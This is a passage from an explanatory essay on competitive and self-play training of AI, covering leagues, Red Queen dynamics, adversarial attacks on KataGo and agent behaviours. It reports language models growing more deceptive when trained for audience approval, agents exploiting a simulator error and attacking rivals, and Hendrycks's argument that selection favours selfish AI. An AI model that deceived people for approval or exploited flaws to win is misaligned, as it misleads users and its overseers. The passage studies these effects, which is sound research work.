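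The experimenters controlled how the bacteria mixed and when they got fresh food, but they carried the strains over in whatever proportions growth and killing had produced. If they had instead put equal numbers of each strain in every new flask, they would have kept all three, and success in one flask would have had no effect on the next. Fictitious self-play treats its stored policies more like this equal restocking.

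### Who decides how common a rival is?

AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play is closer to natural selection than sampling with fixed probabilities is, because a snapshot's results affect how often it appears. But the engineers decide how. Under the rule that favours evenly matched opponents, for example, a snapshot that nearly always wins appears less often than a weaker one that wins half its games.

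These shares also differ from shares of a population. Each learner has its own set of probabilities, so a snapshot can be common for one learner and rare for another. A snapshot that stops appearing also stays in storage and can return, unlike a lost strain of bacteria.

PSRO also uses results to set the shares, through a meta-strategy that the developer chooses. Switching to another meta-strategy can change the shares completely, even if no policy plays better or worse.

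In population-based training, developers also write the rule for copying and choose the score it uses. They can make winners spread faster or slower, or stop the copying altogether. But once the rule is in place, a network's success determines how many copies it leaves, as it does for the lizards. The table compares the designs, with Capture the Flag listed separately because population-based training doesn't otherwise require opponents:

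| Design | Do opponents change? | Frequency-dependent payoff? | Stored variants? | Are winners copied? | What sets the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-loss training | no opponents | no | no | no | nothing, as there is only one model |
| Plain self-play | yes | only in that the score depends on the current opponent | no | no | nothing, as there is only one current model |
| Fictitious self-play | yes, as the record grows | yes | yes | no | a rule that counts all past policies equally |
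| PSRO | between rounds | yes | yes | no | the developer's meta-strategy |
| Final AlphaStar league | yes | yes | yes | no | the engineers' matchmaking rules |
| Population-based training on a fixed task | no opponents | no | no, only current ones | yes | success, through the developers' copying rule |
| Capture the Flag | yes | yes | no, only current ones | yes | success, through the developers' copying rule |
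| Side-blotched lizards | yes | yes | no, only living ones | yes, by reproduction | reproductive success |

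## Do the models improve, or only keep pace with each other?

Two rivals that keep adapting to each other can stay evenly matched for years, whether both have become much stronger or neither has. Similarly, Leigh Van Valen, who gave Red Queen dynamics their name, found no sign in fossils that species get better at avoiding extinction, though they should if natural selection keeps improving them.

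### Van Valen's fossils

Van Valen collected data on how long 25,000 groups of related organisms had lasted, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* recounts. For each kind of organism, he plotted how many groups survived for at least a given time. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, gives the pattern as

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = -\lambda N, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

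Here $N$ is the number of groups still alive after $t$ million years, and $\lambda$ is the extinction rate. Surprisingly, $\lambda$ stayed constant, so a group that had lasted 50 million years was no safer than a new one. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, half the groups disappear within $\ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 6.9$ million years, and half of the rest in the next 6.9 million.

Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species' environment consists largely of other species. When a predator gets faster, its prey are worse off until they adapt too. Because every species keeps adapting in this way, none becomes safer on average.

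The fossils are weak evidence for this explanation, because extinction rates would also be constant if groups died out through random accidents unrelated to their rivals. Biologists also dispute whether the rate is constant. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that later work has questioned the fossil evidence, while Solé says the rate does seem constant in some well-preserved groups. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) used a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

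### Escalation and fluctuation

Biologists now use the Red Queen's name for several patterns. One is escalation, in which both sides gain ability. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) described how an adaptation in predators can lead to a counter-adaptation in prey, and so on in a runaway arms race. In an example from Brockhurst and colleagues, camellias have evolved thicker fruit walls, and the weevils that feed on them have evolved longer snouts.

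When strategies fluctuate, old ones return. For example, parasites that can infect the most common type of host spread, which gives rarer types an advantage. Once a rare type becomes common, parasites adapt to it, and the earlier type can recover. Types of side-blotched lizard rise and fall in the same way, though parasites don't drive the cycle.

Brockhurst and colleagues add a pattern they call a chase, in which the victim keeps finding new ways to be different and the exploiter keeps following. The strategies are new, but neither side necessarily gets better overall.

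A single contest can switch from escalation to fluctuation. In a laboratory experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, a bacterium at first became more resistant to a virus, and the virus became better at infecting it. But the disadvantages of resistance grew, and eventually different types of resistance and infection replaced one another without either side getting stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance has greater disadvantages, the same bacterium and virus showed only fluctuation.

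Dawkins and Krebs think that species that compete on equal terms rarely escalate, because they tend to diverge. Two bird species that eat the same seeds, for instance, might evolve to eat different ones. A model in a league cannot avoid competition this way, because the developers choose its opponents and reward it only for beating them.

### Why win rates can't tell them apart

Suppose a developer trains a single line of models and saves one snapshot per generation. In an escalating line, each generation gains 100 Elo points. In a fluctuating line, the model switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If a draw counts as half a win, the latest model does as follows against its ancestors:

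| Opponent | Win rate with escalation | Win rate with fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| a copy of itself | 50% | 50% |
| 1 generation older | 64% | 100% |
| 2 generations older | 76% | 0% |
| 3 generations older | 85% | 50% |
| 4 generations older | 91% | 100% |
| 5 generations older | 95% | 0% |

The two lines look identical when tested against opponents from the same generation, and the line that is going in circles looks better when they are tested against the previous generation. Only tests against older opponents show which line is going in circles.

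Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless", because the opponents change along with the players. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test in 1995, when they were evolving neural networks to chase and evade each other. Their method works like this:

1. Save the best pursuer and the best evader from every generation.
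2. After training, play each pursuer against the evaders from its own generation and all earlier ones.
3. Show the results as a grid of shaded squares, with one row per pursuer and one column per evader.

If the pursuers have kept improving, the shading changes smoothly, because each one does better the earlier its opponent is from. Regular cycling produces diagonal stripes.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of these plots in published research. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and the other ten showed an irregular, tartan-like patchwork. None had regular stripes. Using rock-paper-scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock showed that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce the patchwork, which researchers had sometimes taken as evidence of cycling.

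A model that beats all its ancestors might still lose to a strategy that none of them used. Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish three kinds of progress: local (against current opponents), historical (against past ones) and global (against new ones). They say that earlier competitive co-evolution experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and that the evolving populations usually abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. This can't be true of self-play in general, since AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish, which it never met in training.

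### Parasites and a hall of fame

Danny Hillis had an unusually good outside measure in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three numbers. Without the last comparison, the network fails on 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 but still sorts the other four possible orders, so it would get a perfect score on a test that included only those four.

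Hillis wanted networks that could sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. He evolved them alongside a population of "parasites", small sets of test cases. Networks scored by sorting the cases, and parasites scored by containing cases that the networks got wrong. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes the purpose as forcing the networks to be general. Once most networks could sort a given set of cases, parasites with harder cases spread.

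Hillis's best network needed 65 comparisons when evolved without parasites and 61 with them, one more than the best human design at the time. The networks started with the first 32 comparisons of that design. Still, the improvement was more than success against the current parasites, since anyone can count a network's comparisons and check that it sorts every possible input.

Some later researchers measured progress less well. Jan Paredis used much the same method to evolve arrangements of queens on a chessboard against a population of constraints. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) finds that his results lacked proper measurements of the method's performance.

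Most games have no such simple measure, so Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew looked for ways to make progress more likely. Their *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997) introduced the hall of fame, which stores the best player from each past generation. New players face some of these old champions as well as their current opponents. Over twenty years later, OpenAI used a similar method when it trained the neural network OpenAI Five against its own past snapshots.

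Rosin and Belew also gave players more points for beating opponents that few others could beat. If $N_j$ members of a population can beat opponent $j$, each of them gets $1/N_j$ points for beating it. For example, if nine players can beat one opponent, each gets a ninth of a point, while the only player who can beat another opponent gets a full point. A player with a rare skill can therefore survive even if it loses most of its games. AlphaStar's prioritised matchmaking also gives difficult opponents more influence, but does so by making the learner play them more often.

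A hall of fame directly rewards historical progress. It can't guarantee global progress, because it contains only strategies that have already appeared.

### When one side gets too strong

Arms races can also stall. Cartlidge and Bullock describe disengagement, in which one population gets so far ahead that all members of the other get the same score. If every attacker loses every game, for example, those that came closest to winning score no better than the rest. Parents are then chosen at random, and the attackers may lose whatever skill they had.

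The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. SPIRAL and many other methods compare each result with the learner's average. If one player wins every game, neither player learns anything, because each player's results always equal its average.

Two of the designs described earlier guard against this: AlphaStar's struggling main exploiters switch to older opponents, and Absolute Zero doesn't reward impossible tasks.

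In nature, one side may get ahead because it has more at stake. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses the race loses only its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits. A zero-sum reward gives both sides equal stakes, but one may still have an easier task, a larger network or, like the main agent in Tencent's StarCraft league, more training.

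### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game, and tested them against both past and unfamiliar opponents. The programs, called warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. They take turns executing instructions, and a warrior dies when all its processes have crashed. Some warriors scatter crash instructions around the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

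Kumar and colleagues began each run with a warrior written by a human, then repeated these steps:

1. Use a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify many warriors.
2. Test each one in battles against the champions of earlier rounds.
3. Freeze the best as the new champion and add it to the opponents for the next round.

In a battle with $N$ warriors that lasts $\mathcal{T}$ time steps, the survivors at each step share $N/\mathcal{T}$ points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the other gets 1.5. A warrior scores more by staying alive and by killing the others early, since fewer survivors then share the points.

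Within each round, the method stores warriors in a grid, arranged by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior can replace only the one in its own square. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single square, so that each had to compete with every other, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

They first ran the method for only one round, separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. The resulting specialists collectively beat or tied with 283 of them. But the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of the warriors, so most had learned to exploit one opponent without becoming good at the game.

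The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior and lasting many rounds. Kumar and colleagues varied the history length $K$, the number of past champions that each new warrior had to face. With $K = 1$, a new warrior faced only the latest champion, as in self-play against the previous version. The longest history was $K = 10$, which they call full Digital Red Queen.

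To test for global progress, the champions played 317 human-written warriors they had not faced in training. On average, the share of these warriors that a champion beat or tied with increased over the rounds at every history length. One particularly strong champion beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4%.

A longer memory suppressed three-way cycles among the champions, with 77% fewer at $K = 10$ than at $K = 1$. But the champions still improved with a short memory, even though they cycled more often, so escalation and fluctuation can happen together.

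However, the $K = 1$ runs retained more from earlier rounds than plain self-play does. Kumar and colleagues seeded every round's search with all the earlier champions, even those that were no longer opponents, so an old skill could return without the language model having to reinvent it.

### The same behaviour from different code

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human-written warriors, and these lists varied less between runs as the rounds went on. They compared this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately.

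Part of the convergence may reflect the warriors' improvement, since any two programs that beat nearly everyone will have similar scores, even if they win in different ways. The game may also favour a particular style. The most successful warriors tended to start many processes, which makes them hard to kill because an opponent has to stop every one. The convergence was weak, though. It didn't appear in every run, and the trend that Kumar and colleagues fitted implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

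Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run over time. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because their fitness function changes less each round. When a warrior faces all previous champions, the newest is one of two opponents in round 2 but only one of ten in round 10. Fictitious play stabilises for a similar reason. The slowing change in the fitness function can't explain why separate runs became more alike, since they started from different warriors and did not interact.

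Each round in *Digital Red Queen* is an ordinary search against fixed opponents. Old champions never adapt to new ones, so this isn't really the continuing mutual adaptation that the title implies. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future versions could let many programs adapt at once, as species do.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Programs trained by self-play beat the best humans at Go, so by most outside measures they have made great global progress. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for an exception to that progress. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it played weaker versions of KataGo first so that it would win often enough to learn.

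The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones while it surrounded that ring with its own. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

The adversary was otherwise a bad player that amateurs could beat. This makes a cycle, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The idea that skilful play leaves little room for cycles therefore has limits, because KataGo was far stronger than human players and still vulnerable to a policy far weaker than they are.

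Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. Another repeatedly trained the program against new adversaries, much as AlphaStar's main agents train against exploiters. The third replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

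This resembles a chase more than a cycle, because the defenders could still stop an old attack, but the attackers found a variation that the defence didn't cover. The test is harsh because the defender can't adapt while the adversary trains against it, but any program released with fixed weights is in the same position.

### What leagues encourage

League designs encourage escalation and suppress fluctuation, because a model that drops an old defence still faces the old attack. In nature, a species may evolve a weaker defence when the defence does it more harm than good. Brockhurst and colleagues mention a possible example, in which the poison levels of some newts don't match the resistance of the snakes that eat them.

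In AlphaStar's tests, adding past opponents to self-play made the agents much better at beating their own older versions, which is historical progress. AlphaStar's success against held-out strategies is better evidence of global progress, but the Go results show that a program can do well against nearly everyone and still lose to an opponent that looks for a weakness the program's training never exposed.

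## What behaviour has competitive training produced?

Models trained in competition have learned to use tools, feint, attack rivals and bluff, and some language models now make more false claims. Competition may not have been necessary, since a model might learn the same behaviour against a frozen opponent, or from the same reward with no opponent. The cleanest test would keep the reward the same and change only whether the rivals learn, but few experiments do this.

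### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each team had one to three players, who could grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers couldn't move during the first 96, and nobody scored. At every later step, the hiders got 1 point if they were all out of sight and −1 otherwise, while the seekers got the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a 10-point penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents got nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

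All the agents shared one network, which learned by self-play. Their strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| the start | both | seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 25 million | hiders | build a fort from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | seekers | use a ramp to jump into the fort |
| 110 million | hiders | move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
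| 380 million | seekers | climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort |
| later | hiders | lock every box before building the fort |

Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't on the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and holding it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage.

Hiders also learned to divide the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, the hiders learned to work together without evolved rewards.

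Competition alone wasn't enough to produce the whole sequence. Fewer strategies appeared when games varied less, and training also failed when each update used a quarter of the usual experience or less.

### Did the hiders and seekers need each other?

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with curiosity training, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. Agents trained this way moved boxes a lot when the reward tracked only the boxes' positions. When it also tracked the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved them much less. Hide-and-seek led to useful behaviour without anyone having to choose what to track.

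But the curious agents had a different reward, under which a fort had no value, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rivals that learn from the effect of the hide-and-seek reward. A better test would train new seekers against frozen hiders that already build forts. The seekers would probably still learn to use the ramps, because getting into the fort would be rewarded just as much.

But to run that test, a developer would first need hiders that build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps until seekers start using them. Competition probably supplied the sequence of problems, and the agents solved each one through ordinary reinforcement learning. The same applies to surfing. Any optimiser can exploit a simulator error if doing so raises its reward, but this one was not much use to the seekers until the hiders had locked the ramps away.

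The skills transferred only partly to other tasks. On three of five tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents that started from scratch or from curiosity training. Another test was to build a shelter around an object, which seems similar to building a fort, but the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and reached the same score. SPIRAL's language models improved at mathematics after playing simple games, while the hide-and-seek agents had trouble reusing even a closely related skill.

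### Wrestling and penalty kicks

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used rewards for winning to train simulated bodies, some humanoid and some four-legged. They designed four games:

- **Run to Goal:** two agents face each other, and each tries to reach the far side first.
- **You Shall Not Pass:** one agent tries to get past another, which must block it and stay standing.
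- **Sumo:** each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- **Kick and Defend:** one agent takes a penalty kick and the other defends the goal.

Agents usually gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing. In Sumo, both agents also lost 1,000 for a draw, so they had no reason to settle for one.

An untrained humanoid can't even stand, so it would almost never win by chance. The researchers therefore began with a small reward $s_t$ at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, then gradually replaced it with the reward $R$ for the result at the final step $T$:

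$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ fell from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, only the result counted.

In You Shall Not Pass, blockers learned to raise an arm and their opponents learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers learned to knock each other over with their heads. In one Sumo run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the defender. None of these moves was rewarded directly. The defender's style is a less clear case. To make its play look more realistic, the researchers gave it 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet if it also stopped the shot.

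Other agents kept the reward for basic skills throughout training. The wrestlers among them learned to stand in the middle of the ring, the defenders stayed upright without defending, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose early rewards had faded out beat them clearly. Both groups trained against opponents that were learning, however, so this test shows the value of rewarding only the result and doesn't measure the value of competition.

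Another test showed that the choice of training opponents affected how well agents fought. Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version won 25% of matches against agents trained in other ways. Those that trained against versions from the second half of training won 63%, and those that trained against versions from all of training won 35%. Four-legged wrestlers did best when they trained against versions from all of training. The test did not include a group that trained against a single frozen opponent.

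The balance that agents learned by wrestling also helped them in a different task. In a simulated wind, a Sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. But the walking agent had never been pushed in training, and an agent trained alone to stand against random pushes might have done as well as the Sumo agent.

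Similar contests have since moved to real robots. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) shows a demonstration match in which a four-legged attacker had learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal, and the defender had learned to move early to intercept the rebound.

### Attacks on rivals when apples are scarce

In these games, agents had to beat an opponent to get a reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that agents can also learn to attack each other without a direct reward for doing so.

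In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but neither agent gains or loses points for a hit. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. Each agent had its own network, and training lasted 40 million steps.

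Agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences emerged early and generally lasted.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, and 0.2 grow back per step in total. Two peaceful agents get 0.1 each. If one spends 10 steps attacking instead of collecting, it gives up 1 apple. Removing its rival for 25 steps then lets it collect an extra 0.1 apples per step, or 2.5 in total, so it ends up 1.5 apples ahead. If the rival returns after 5 steps, the attacker gains only 0.5 and ends up 0.5 behind. If 0.4 apples grow back per step, both agents can already collect at their maximum rate, so an attack gains nothing.

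Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings with aggressive ones from the scarce settings. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent did better by attacking, no matter what the other did, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

Agents that put more weight on future rewards attacked more, since an attack takes time now and brings rewards later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative instead. Two wolves earn more reward if both are near the prey when one catches it, and coordinating is harder than hunting alone.

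The attacks require a rival, but the rival may not need to learn. Removing one that followed a fixed route would free just as many apples, and any good optimiser of the apple reward should discover this. Both agents were learning in all these experiments, so the results don't directly test whether the rival has to learn.

### Why game-playing programs bluff

In games with hidden information, players can gain by misleading each other. Suppose two poker players are playing for a pot of 1 chip. The first has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise, and only she knows which. She can check, which ends the game and reveals the hands, or bet 1 more chip. If she bets, the second player can fold or pay 1 chip to call.

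If she bets only with winning hands, he should always fold. She then wins the 1-chip pot half the time, for an average of 0.5. Now suppose she also bets with a fraction $b$ of her losing hands. A call wins 2 chips for him if she is bluffing and loses 1 if she isn't, so his average gain is

$$\frac{b}{1+b}\cdot 2 - \frac{1}{1+b}\cdot 1 = \frac{2b-1}{1+b}$$

This is zero when $b = 1/2$. If she bluffs with half her losing hands, he can't gain by calling or folding more often, and her average rises to 0.75. Her best strategy therefore includes bluffing, and a program that calculated the equilibrium without playing any games would bluff too.

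Competition still matters for a program that has to learn, because an opponent that adapts punishes both never bluffing and bluffing with every losing hand. Against a fixed opponent that always calls, every bluff loses a chip, so the program would learn never to bluff. Against one that always folds, it would learn to bluff with every losing hand.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI systems, describes how the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not then part of top-level play. Players can overbet with a strong hand or as a bluff, so the example does not show how often Libratus bluffed.

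The evidence from Stratego is more detailed. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes several bluffs by DeepNash, which learned by regularised self-play. Stratego players can see where their opponent's pieces are, but don't learn what a piece is until it meets one of their own. The higher number wins, except that the weak Spy can capture the 10 by attacking it.

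In one game, DeepNash used a Scout, which is only a 2, to chase an 8 as though the Scout were the 10. Its human opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another, DeepNash moved its 10 as though it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash also did not capture a 6 with its 9 when it could have, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

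DeepNash learned without any human games, so it can't have copied these tactics from people. Its training aimed only at an equilibrium of the game, and the network had no separate component for modelling what an opponent believed. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally interpret the moves that way. They chose the bluffs as illustrations and don't report how often DeepNash bluffed. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people, but no experiment measured how much the bluffs contributed.

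### Language models competing for an audience

Bluffing is within the rules of poker and Stratego. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models would also become less honest if they trained to win over an audience. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the tasks were to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each task, training worked like this:

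1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 people with different backgrounds, who each choose one message.
3. The original model trains to imitate the message that most of them preferred.

If $a$ is the product, candidate or story and $m_y$ is the winning message, this training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

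A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages per task for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Type of content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
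| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source said at least 78. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. Populist language in the election statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

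The gains in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The evidence for dishonesty is weaker. In sales, each model produced only three or four extra misleading pitches per 1,024. El and Zou averaged three rounds of GPT-4o's checks, which reduces labelling errors but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine results from different models.

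El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### Was it competition or the audience?

In El and Zou's experiment, the same model wrote both messages in each pair, so there is no separate rival that learns. The audience doesn't learn either. The training copies winning messages rather than winning models.

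This is enough to spread exaggeration. Suppose 10% of a model's messages exaggerate, and an exaggerated message beats a plain one 60% of the time. Both messages exaggerate in 1% of pairs and exactly one does in 18%, so the share of exaggerated messages among the winners is

$$0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.18 = 0.118$$

A model that imitated the winners perfectly would exaggerate in 11.8% of its messages, up from 10%. Training a single model against any fixed judge with this preference, such as customers who rate one pitch at a time, could produce the same result.

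The audience's preferences may not have caused all of the change. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other. A model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair would show how much of the change came from the extra training itself. El and Zou suggest that real people might penalise false claims, because people can draw on knowledge that the simulated audience lacked.

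If one firm's model gained customers by exaggerating, its competitors would have more reason to train theirs to do the same. The experiment shows what one round of training for approval can do, but not whether this competition would lead to more and more exaggeration.

### When players share the reward

Training with other agents can also reward helpfulness. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a game that rewards players for hiding information from their opponent. Ataraxos beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. The same general techniques produced a state-of-the-art program for Hanabi, a cooperative card game that rewards players for giving their partners useful hints about cards those partners can't see.

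Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, adapted training against past opponents to a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Both get the same reward for every delivery, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 pairs of identical cooks by self-play from different random starting weights, and save each network at the beginning, middle and end of training.
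2. Freeze these 96 snapshots and train a new cook to work well with all of them.

The pool resembles a league, except that its members are partners rather than opponents. The networks learn different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The early snapshots serve as unskilled partners.

Sharing a reward isn't enough to make an agent a good partner for strangers. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained only with each other did very well together but much worse with a model of human play. Strouse and colleagues found that it helped a lot to train a new agent with older snapshots of its training partners as well as the fully trained versions. In a cooking game, teams with a partner trained to imitate people averaged 10.6 deliveries when the new agent had trained with all the snapshots, and 4.7 when it had trained only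 with the fully trained ones. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

In the next stage, 114 people played with different agents. Teams that included the fictitious co-play agent scored highest, and people preferred it to the others. It moved around its partners better, whereas some participants complained that other agents got stuck until the human player moved out of the way.

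The new cook learned all this with frozen partners, so its cooperation didn't depend on them adapting to it. The shared reward made helping worthwhile, and it learned from the variety of partners to help in ways that suited unfamiliar people. The tasks also differ from those in the competitive games, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But hide-and-seek has a similar contrast within one game, where the same network learned to share work with teammates and to shut opponents out.

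The agent also cooperates only to the extent that it is rewarded for doing so. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish and all the training partners had learned to make it. When a person wanted to make tomato soup instead, the fictitious co-play agent disrupted the person's plan.

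## Does competition in training favour selfish or power-seeking goals?

In the apple-gathering experiment, agents earned points only for apples, but some learned to shoot their rivals. We can't tell from the reward or the aggression what goal, if any, the agents would pursue in a different environment.

A reward is a number that training uses to adjust the weights, making whatever the network did before a high score more likely in similar situations. A goal here means something a model steers towards in new situations, by new means if the old ones stop working. After training, a StarCraft agent might aim to win, aim to destroy buildings, or just have a huge collection of good responses to familiar situations. These three kinds of agent would play much the same in ordinary games, but they would play differently if the rules changed so that the first player to lose every building won.

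"Selfish" is ambiguous too. Dan Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI system's information to spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Boudry and Friederich call a system selfish in the full sense only if it has an unconditional goal of continuing to exist, regardless of what its designers want. A chess program doesn't qualify, because its "goal" of winning applies only within a game and it has no concept of itself.

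Competition might produce selfish goals because selfish systems leave more copies of themselves, or because power and survival help systems win. These arguments are separate, and one could apply to a league even if the other doesn't.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks made the argument from copying in 2023. He expects AI development to meet Lewontin's conditions because companies will use many different AI systems, some will do better than others, and developers will copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. It can favour altruism between relatives or between partners who return favours, but Hendrycks thinks people and much more capable machines are unlikely to have either relationship.

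Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. If it earns more, other firms will copy it, and its looser rule will spread without anyone deciding that AI systems should be less honest. Hendrycks also expects firms to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, since firms that refuse will lose to their competitors.

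### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people control which dogs breed, and often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. Many breeds have therefore become meek and obedient, though breeders who wanted fighting dogs have made other breeds aggressive. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because a military could likewise select AI systems for lethality.

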